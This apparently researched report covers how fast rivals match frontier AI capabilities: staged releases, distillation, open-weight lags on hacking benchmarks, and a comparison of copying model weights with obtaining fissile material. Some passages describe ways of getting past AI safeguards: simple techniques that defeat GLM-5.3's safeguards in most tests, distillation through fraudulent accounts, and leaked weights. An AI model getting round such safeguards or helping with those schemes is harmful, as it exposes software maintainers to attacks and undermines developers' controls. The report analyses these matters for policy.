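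Before travelling to the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said its aims were to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

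Governments would naturally want a channel for reporting incidents after the summer of 2026, and Bessent had been the American official most worried about Mythos since April. An influence is therefore plausible, but no participant has publicly said that either event led to the dialogue. The two governments had held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 dialogue resumed and widened these earlier talks, and trade negotiations provided the occasion for it.

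### Marketing, or a bid for favourable rules

Many people suspect that companies are advertising when they say their products are frighteningly powerful. This suspicion dates back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and critics called the decision a publicity stunt. That November, OpenAI released the full model, which was weak by later standards, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

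A harsher version of the charge is that companies raise the alarm to obtain rules that hurt their competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, a hypothetical audit costing $10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% from one that earns $50 million. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. According to Baker Botts, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has likewise warned against letting companies use safety worries to win rules that serve as an anti-competitive "moat".

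Anthropic's interests are fairly consistent with the charge. The Mythos announcement promoted a product with a price list, told potential customers that they were in danger and came seven months before the company sold shares to the public. CSIS observed that agencies and firms around the world then scrambled for access. Anthropic also wrote that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a belief that suits its interests as an American AI company. The accord gives six large companies a forum for setting standards together, and plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow development.

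Independent tests mostly support Anthropic's claim about what the model could do, though they weaken it somewhat. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company's network, which it did in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute could not tell how the model would do against a well-guarded one. Mozilla announced in April that a single new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla had early access to the model, but it had little to gain from exaggerating the number of flaws in its own product.

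Other outsiders were less impressed. AISLE, a company that sells a competing AI security service, gave small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code from some of Anthropic's examples, and many of them spotted the same flaws. Mythos is therefore not the only model that can recognise such flaws, but AISLE had told the models where to look, and finding the right few lines among millions is much of the work. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a tool that billions of devices use to transfer data, received a report that listed five flaws in it as confirmed. His team accepted one and rated it minor. He concluded that the excitement over the model was mainly marketing. Curl is a hard test because it is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, but the result is still a reason not to assume that thousands of reported flaws include thousands of serious ones.

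The theory that Anthropic wanted favourable rules is harder to reconcile with what followed. The Mythos announcement did not lead to a licensing system, and the June order expressly ruled one out. Ten days after that order, the government treated the danger Anthropic had advertised as a reason to shut down Anthropic's best products. If the company was trying to steer regulators, it did so badly. Several of the richest people in the industry, who would also have gained from barriers to competition, lobbied against the May draft. These outcomes do not show what Anthropic intended, since it may have sought favourable rules and failed to get them.

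Officials faced with an alarming demonstration need somebody other than the developer to test the claim. They don't need to settle the developer's motives, which are usually mixed and can't be observed. Britain could test the claim within a week because it already had a team, computers and an agreement with Anthropic before April. A government without those has to either trust a company that profits from alarm or wait for an incident like the one in July.

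## How long rivals take to match a demonstrated capability

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that other developers would soon have models with similar hacking abilities. Software maintainers had until then to repair the flaws the model had found. How long rivals take to match a capability depends on how hard it is to build and how much they can copy from the leader.

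### Five routes to the same capability

| Route | What the follower needs | What it gains from the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing work already under way | Its own method, staff and chips | Little, except a reason to release sooner |
| Rebuilding from a published method | Engineers, data and chips | Instructions, and proof that they work |
| Rebuilding from the existence proof alone | Engineers, data, chips and researchers who can find the method | Confidence that the search can succeed |
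| Distillation | A capable model of its own and many of the leader's outputs | Training examples, if the leader also gives access |
| Copying the weights | Hardware to run the model, and a leak, theft or release | Knowledge of what is worth taking |

Copying a model's weights is the quickest way to match its capabilities, unless the developer guards them well. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum. Anyone with suitable hardware could then download and run the same model.

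Distillation takes longer because the follower has to train its own model and can copy only what the leader lets users see. Rebuilding a capability knowing only that it is possible can be faster than it sounds, because researchers in the field have often narrowed the possible methods to a few, and they can learn from news of a success which one deserves more computing power.

Laboratories combine these routes, and withholding a model blocks only some of them. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, which protected the weights and made distillation difficult. This could not stop a rival that was already building something similar, and the announcement showed everyone else that the attempt was worthwhile.

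### GPT-2 and the limits of a staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a paper that described the model's design and how OpenAI had collected its training text. The company released only the smallest of four versions at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

On 20 August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own model of the same size, which they had made using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their release came 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and 75 days before OpenAI published the full model.

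The 189 days probably overstate how long the work took, because some people who could have published a copy chose not to. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had rebuilt the model, then decided against releasing it after talking to OpenAI. The staged release therefore delayed public downloads of a comparable model by about six months, partly because other groups cooperated, but it delayed other groups from having one by less.

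GPT-2 was cheap to rebuild, and the paper contained most of the method. Its successor was far more expensive.

### Who rebuilt GPT-3, and what slowed them

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and later sold access to it, but kept the weights private. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy, and gave the weights to researchers who applied.

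Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run, and that Meta spent $1.7 million on its copy two years later. Including trial runs and failures, the estimated totals were about $49 million and $6 million. Newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, explain much of the saving. Published research and free software had also made the job easier, and Meta needed a core team of 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

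Even at the lower price, few organisations managed it. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind had come from an AI company with more than $10 million, or from such a company working with a university or a government. The volunteer group EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded. The main obstacle was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of experienced engineers. Data and ideas were much less of a problem, since data was comparatively cheap and most ideas were public.

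DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips, the engineers and the data. Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful and that making models larger would bring such predictable gains. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up its imitators. The demonstration therefore helped the best-equipped rivals most, as Bostrom's phrase about a "suitably prepared developer" would suggest.

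Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have needed about six months, with a range of one to eighteen, either to build a model as good as GPT-3 or to discover the "scaling laws" behind it, which describe how language models improve with size, data and computing. If a rival had discovered the scaling laws after six months and then taken seven months to build a model, as DeepMind did, it would have finished 13 months after GPT-3, so publication would have saved it six months. If the rival would have built the model itself after six months, publication saved it nothing. Cottier's central estimate thus implies that publication saved the fastest rival between zero and six months, although his range allows for considerably more.

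Gopher also shows that publication dates can overstate how long a rival took to catch up. DeepMind trained it by December 2020 but did not publish it until December 2021. Measured to publication, the catch-up time was about 18 months, but the real one was seven. Cottier estimates that the paper could have been ready nine months sooner, and that DeepMind waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

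### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of its o1 reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The model worked through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI showed users only a summary of that work, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

OpenAI showed DeepSeek that a model like o1 was possible and also disclosed some of how it worked. It said that it trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards good answers. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. These were strong hints for DeepSeek, which already used reinforcement learning. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had described the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1.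 It put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview.

The 130 days therefore reflect at least two factors. DeepSeek was already working on reasoning, and o1 gave it reason to put more effort into that work. OpenAI later said it also had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained some of them.

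Whether R1 had caught up is also debatable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, combined several benchmarks from the period into one score, on which R1 was 12.1 points below the frontier. An improved version closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. DeepSeek therefore took either four months or more than eight to match OpenAI, depending on how close counts as a match.

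### Working out a lag

Most current measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones that only their developers can run. This comparison is more useful for judging proliferation than for comparing OpenAI with Google, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score, find the earliest frontier model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. The research institute Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Four closed models matter for the comparison:

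| Closed model | Release date | Score | Days before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 256 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 153 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 130 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 74 |

Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so it matched the frontier as it was just before Gemini 3 Pro's release on 18 November. It was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind when it was released. The lag grew by a day each day after that, and would have reached 191 days by 28 May, when Epoch's analysis ended, if no better open-weight model had appeared.

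Because these scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if it beats that model in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous test. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against GPT-5.2 Pro and failed it against GPT-5.3 Codex, its lag on release would fall from 153 days to 74.

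Averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag was four months by the generous test and six months if the open-weight model had to score higher. A separate calculation supports the longer figure. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals almost seven months of progress.

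It is not clear whether the lag is shrinking. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that it had averaged three months since the start of 2023, slightly less than Epoch's later figure. But Cloutier and his co-authors find that catch-up time has halved with each new kind of model. By their measure, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first model good enough to carry out long tasks alone.

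Both findings could be true, because Epoch averages the lag across ordinary improvements, while Cloutier and colleagues time the response to a few breakthroughs. The breakthroughs are more relevant to the effect of demonstrations, but the finding that response time halved depends on three cases and on where each one starts. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2. If they had measured from GPT-5.2, the response time would have fallen by less than a third.

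People who want to run a model at home have to wait longer, because the best open-weight models need expensive servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### Lags in hacking ability

General scores can hide large differences between skills, and governments care most about a few dangerous skills, such as hacking. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight and closed models on hacking. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the open-weight models' lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models from January to September 2025.

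| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

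GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory also known as Zhipu. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar conclusions, finding that the model's hacking ability resembled that of Opus 4.6 and its general ability resembled that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to run, with a long attempt at the simulated attack costing an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

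The Last Ones is a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model on it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

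The time rivals take to catch up therefore depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos and could also finish it, but much less reliably. On the ExploitBench hacking test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

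Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, according to Axios (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers then tested the model and concluded that models like Mythos Preview had now reached the public (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026).

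That comparison gives a catch-up time of 129 days. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it competes with Z.ai and does not publish its own weights, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Epoch's figure is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scored level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Both results could be right if GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos at building exploits but was weaker at other kinds of hacking.

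A rival can match a demonstrated capability and still be behind the frontier. While Z.ai was working towards the level of April's Mythos Preview, American developers released several better models.

Even the April level is dangerous for software maintainers, though. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. In late October, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

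### Sixteen days between Mythos and GPT-5.5

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview much sooner than any open-weight developer did. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April also succeeded three times.

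A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish a lead over GPT-5.5, since two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Results on the six longest of the institute's other hacking tasks also suggest that the models are nearly equal. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after the testers lifted a limit on how much text it could produce.

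Nobody can train a frontier model in 16 days. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model, and spent much of that time on safety testing. Even if OpenAI had reacted when Anthropic's draft announcement leaked in late March, it would have had only about four weeks.

The better explanation for OpenAI's quick catch-up is that two companies with similar staff, chips and methods reached a similar level at about the same time. Any catch-up time much shorter than the time needed to train and test a model suggests the same thing. The announcement may still have had a small effect. The newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed the older one within weeks, so late training can raise a model's hacking scores, and OpenAI might have put extra effort into that skill in April.

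### Whether public tests flatter the follower

Developers know what is in a public benchmark and can train their models on similar problems. If open-weight developers do this more than others, their models will look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI thinks this probably happens, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so it warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short.

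Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and his colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to the software that Anthropic supplies with its models and partly to the limits of benchmarks. Epoch also has a test that few developers can have prepared for, in which models reason about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs of half-built pieces. The lag on that test was about seven months.

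Other results suggest that the distortion is modest. AISI used its own tasks and still found a lag of only four months on the short ones. Private tests can also be unfair to open-weight models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated these models' capabilities because it did not run the models on their developers' own services or make a special effort to get the best out of them. Together, the figures for 2026 support a lag of four to seven months for most skills, with the lower end more doubtful than the upper.

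That lag reflects only gaps that have already closed. In July, no open-weight model tested by the two governments had gained full control of a target on ExploitBench. The length of that gap was still unknown, so no average could include it. AISI similarly warns that its figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

The figures also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model had no public benchmark score in September 2026, so benchmark indexes understated how far rivals were behind OpenAI's best work.

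### How much distillation contributes

The best public evidence that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, works comes from DeepSeek. Alongside R1, it released several smaller open-weight models trained on roughly 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, and that version solved 47%. Distillation was cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning alone, at least for a model of that size. DeepSeek added that surpassing the model being distilled would still take stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

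In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. More than 13 million of these came from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and about 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is accurate, a rival can begin distilling a new model within a day of its public release.

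Anthropic could count the exchanges but not see what the laboratories did with the answers. The exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot outnumber the 800,000 examples that greatly improved DeepSeek's small models in its experiment, so they could plausibly have mattered. Those attributed to DeepSeek total less than a fifth of the 800,000, so they are unlikely to explain the overall quality of its models. The comparison is crude, because one exchange may contain a long solution to a hard problem and another almost nothing of use.

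The dispute revived in July, when Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill.

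The dates limit how much Fable can have contributed to Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, but the American export order kept it offline from 12 to 30 June. Customers therefore had it for less than three weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That is long enough to collect examples for the last stage of training but not to build the underlying model. Moonshot could have learned more from older versions of Claude, which had been available for longer.

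Distillation isn't needed to explain the weakness at hacking either, because Moonshot may simply have trained the model less on that skill. GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench a month later, although Z.ai had no ordinary access to Mythos and faced the same filters on other Claude models, so Z.ai evidently had another way to acquire the skill. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the simplest explanation, that Z.ai is very good at its job and has worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone. Its first GLM model dates from March 2021, and in 2022 Cottier singled out its GLM-130B as probably better than GPT-3.

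Without the laboratories' training data, outsiders cannot tell how much distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) helps rivals catch up. It probably saves them time and money on skills that the leader sells openly, but it does not explain how they build the large models they train this way. It explains least about how they match capabilities that a developer demonstrates without offering access.

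### Estimating the effect from a normal lag

The GPT-3 paper probably had a larger effect than the Mythos announcement, even though rivals took longer to match GPT-3. DeepMind might have finished Gopher several months later without the paper, but OpenAI would probably have finished GPT-5.5 at about the same time even if Mythos had not been announced.

A follower's usual lag gives a rough estimate of when it would have succeeded without a demonstration. In its July comparison, AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking. If that lag had continued, one of them would have matched April's Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, at the early end of that range. Even if GLM-5.3 had fully matched Mythos, this would be little evidence that the announcement made Z.ai faster.

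GLM-5.3 seems to have arrived about two months earlier than expected from the older lag of six to ten months. But the lag had already narrowed to five months by late April, when DeepSeek released V4-Pro. DeepSeek must have done nearly all of the work on V4-Pro before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the announcement cannot have caused that narrowing.

Comparing the lag after Mythos with the usual lag can't show how long open-weight developers would have taken if OpenAI and Anthropic had never shown anyone what their models could do. Open-weight developers have watched frontier demonstrations for years, so their usual lag already includes whatever help those demonstrations gave them. A normal lag after Mythos suggests only that this announcement did not speed them up more than earlier ones had.

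## Copying an AI capability compared with obtaining fissile material

Z.ai took 129 days from the Mythos Preview announcement to nearly match that model's score on ExploitBench. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the Soviet Union took 1,484 days to test an atomic bomb, although its spies had obtained a sketch of an American one. Much of the difference is that a trained AI model is a file, while a nuclear weapon needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), which no document can replace.

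### From Hiroshima to the first Soviet test

Soviet leaders knew about the American project for years and did little about it. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later passed on details from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. But according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises the historian David Holloway's research, the secret police chief Lavrentii Beria suspected the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. The country's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff in the spring of 1945, according to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000).

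Two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet government created a committee under Beria to run a crash programme. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked. Soviet leaders had already received much of the same information in secret without acting on it, so the bombing very probably caused the decision to start a crash programme. They were reacting both to proof that a bomb could work and to evidence that the United States would use it. Stalin also expected the Americans to use their monopoly to shape the peace.

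Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released the Smyth Report, an official history that explained which ways of making fissile material had worked and roughly how. The Soviet Union printed 30,000 copies in Russian, according to Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian laboratory that designed the first Soviet bomb. The Russian translators kept a sentence about a reactor problem that American officials had cut from a later edition, so someone had compared the two editions. Cutting the sentence had marked it as important, which is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard. The report contained little about how the plutonium bomb worked, and the Soviet Union got that information from Fuchs.

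None of this gave the Soviet Union any uranium. A country can make fissile material by running natural uranium in a reactor, which turns a little of it into plutonium, or by enriching it, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from its natural 0.7%. Both methods need tons of uranium. The historian Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known supply.

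| Date | Soviet progress |
|---|---|
| May 1945 | Kurchatov's laboratory has 7 tons of uranium oxide |
| December 1946 | First experimental reactor starts, with about 47 tons of uranium and its oxide |
| June 1948 | First plutonium-producing reactor starts, with 150 tons of uranium |
| December 1948 | A plant begins separating plutonium from the used uranium |
| August 1949 | Workers finish the plutonium parts, and the test takes place on the 29th |

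The reactor that made the plutonium held about 25 times as much uranium as Kurchatov's laboratory had in May 1945. Soviet physicists found much of the additional uranium in occupied Germany that May and June, before Hiroshima. They searched several towns called Neustadt before finding more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in a tannery. In all, they brought home about 300 tons of uranium compounds.

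Oleynikov reports that this haul saved the project a year, while Chernyshev says it brought the reactor forward by "several years". Both figures are versions of a single estimate, which Kurchatov reportedly gave to his colleague Yulii Khariton. Even one year would be a quarter of the time between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test.

The plutonium-producing reactor started about 34 months into the 49 between the two events, and the Nuclear Museum says it did not work satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948. The original plan was for a test in 1947. Chernyshev argues that deciding to hurry earlier would hardly have helped, because the country had no uranium. His account is patriotic in tone and this claim excuses the leadership, but the quantities support it.

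Ideas still mattered even though material was scarce, because stolen information helped Kurchatov decide which factories to build. After learning that an American reactor had worked, he concentrated on plutonium in 1943, while the United States was still paying for several methods of enrichment as well. Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage, which implies that espionage saved it roughly two or three years.

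Gordin concludes that the uranium shortage, weak heavy industry and civilian needs slowed the Soviet programme most. Groves had foreseen these obstacles, but he told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. He underestimated how much Stalin would force the country to sacrifice, and uranium proved fairly common once people looked for it. Control of uranium delayed the Soviet bomb, but for much less time than Groves expected.

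American spending also suggests that making fissile material was harder than designing the bomb. *Atomic Audit* (1998), published by the Brookings Institution, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, at about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945. The two sites that made fissile material accounted for 84% of that, and Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, accounted for 4%.

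### Nine states in eight decades

Britain first tested a nuclear bomb in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but it probably built its first in the late 1960s. With the United States and Russia, that makes nine nuclear-armed states. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

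Gordin points out that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took about three and a half years. Every later country knew that a bomb was possible, which may have helped it decide to start, and most had some information about how to make one. But they still had to build factories to produce the fissile material.

Many countries that could have built a bomb decided against it, so the small number of nuclear states does not show how hard it is to obtain fissile material. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that by some estimates 40 countries or more knew how to make nuclear weapons. Treaties, American protection of allies and the fear of provoking neighbours discouraged countries from building them. Technical difficulty made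 those policies easier to enforce, because a country that changed its mind would usually need years and large buildings to make a bomb.

### What inspectors can count

The IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a unit called the significant quantity. This is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. By Chernyshev's figures, the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 1949, just over two significant quantities. American reactors had by then produced about 950 kilograms, nearly 119 significant quantities.

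Inspectors use the unit to decide how often to visit and how small a loss they must be able to detect. They weigh material, take samples and compare the results with the operator's accounts. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could be missing and inspectors could not prove it from the accounts. They therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

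There is no equivalent for a trained model:

| | Fissile material | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What a follower must acquire | Kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | The weights, and chips to run them |
| Effect of using or sharing it | A bomb uses it up, and a donor has less left | The original is unchanged |
| Counting and inspection | Inspectors can weigh and seal it | Nobody can count hidden copies |
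| Making the first | Reactors or enrichment plants, and usually years | A training run that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Making the second | Several more kilograms from the same plants | Minutes of copying |
| Recall | Possible, if the holder gives it up | Impossible to confirm once others have the weights |

Countries have removed fissile material from places where it seemed unsafe. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan with the Kazakh government's agreement. When the LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could not find or delete the copies on people's computers.

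A developer can still withdraw a model kept on its own machines. Anthropic did so for every customer in June 2026 after the American export order. The last row of the table therefore depends on whether the weights have left the developer's control.

### The size of a trillion-parameter model

A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte, and so fits on a portable drive. Using two bytes per weight would double the size, and using half a byte would halve it, usually with some loss of quality. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters and takes up about a terabyte.

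A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would transfer a terabyte (8 trillion bits) in a little over 13 minutes. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take about two and a quarter hours. Real transfers are somewhat slower.

To run the model at a useful speed, the recipient needs enough fast memory to hold all the weights. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. Loading the weights leaves 128 gigabytes for the text the model is processing. Such a server cost very roughly $300,000 to $400,000 in 2025, and renting one at $3 an hour per chip would cost $24 an hour. It draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric kettles.

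Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each active weight and each token of training text. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its weights for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This table assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its advertised speed. The last row adds a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 50 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and close to outside estimates of the largest runs of 2025.

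| Task | Time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a one-terabyte model | 13 minutes | Almost nothing |
| Run it on eight chips | As long as needed | $24 an hour |
| Repeat Kimi K2's main training run on the same eight chips | 29 years | About $6 million |
| Carry out the larger run on the same eight chips | About 5,000 years | About $1 billion |

In practice a developer would use many more chips. With 100,000, the larger run would take about five months. The table also understates the cost of starting from scratch, because it leaves out staff, data, and the trial runs and failures that made up most of GPT-3's estimated computing bill.

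Someone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can begin using them with a single server, but the number of chips they have limits how much they can do. One server can answer only a limited number of requests at a time, so an attacker who wanted to run thousands of copies of the model to search for software flaws would need far more hardware.

### Chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium

Several authors look for something in AI that governments could guard as they guard uranium, and most choose computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case, arguing that large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse customers, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that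 governments track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material.

The supply of chips is in some ways more concentrated than uranium ever was. One Dutch company, ASML, sells all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the best AI chips. Arbel and Tokson, who otherwise think AI knowledge leaks quickly, treat these machines as an exception. They argue that the lead in making them has lasted because it depends on industrial capacity, huge investment and manufacturing skill, which can't be downloaded. Groves's monopoly failed partly because there was more uranium in the ground than he thought, whereas advanced chips have to be manufactured and can't be found in new deposits.

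A large training run is also easy to notice because it uses so much electricity. A hundred thousand chips and their cooling need around 150 megawatts, which requires substations and power contracts that outsiders can see.

Training a model does not use up the chips, which can then train another. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. The model's weights are a closer counterpart to enriched uranium, but unlike uranium they are easy to copy. Controlling chips can therefore slow down anyone who wants to train a new model, but it does much less to stop someone who already has the weights.

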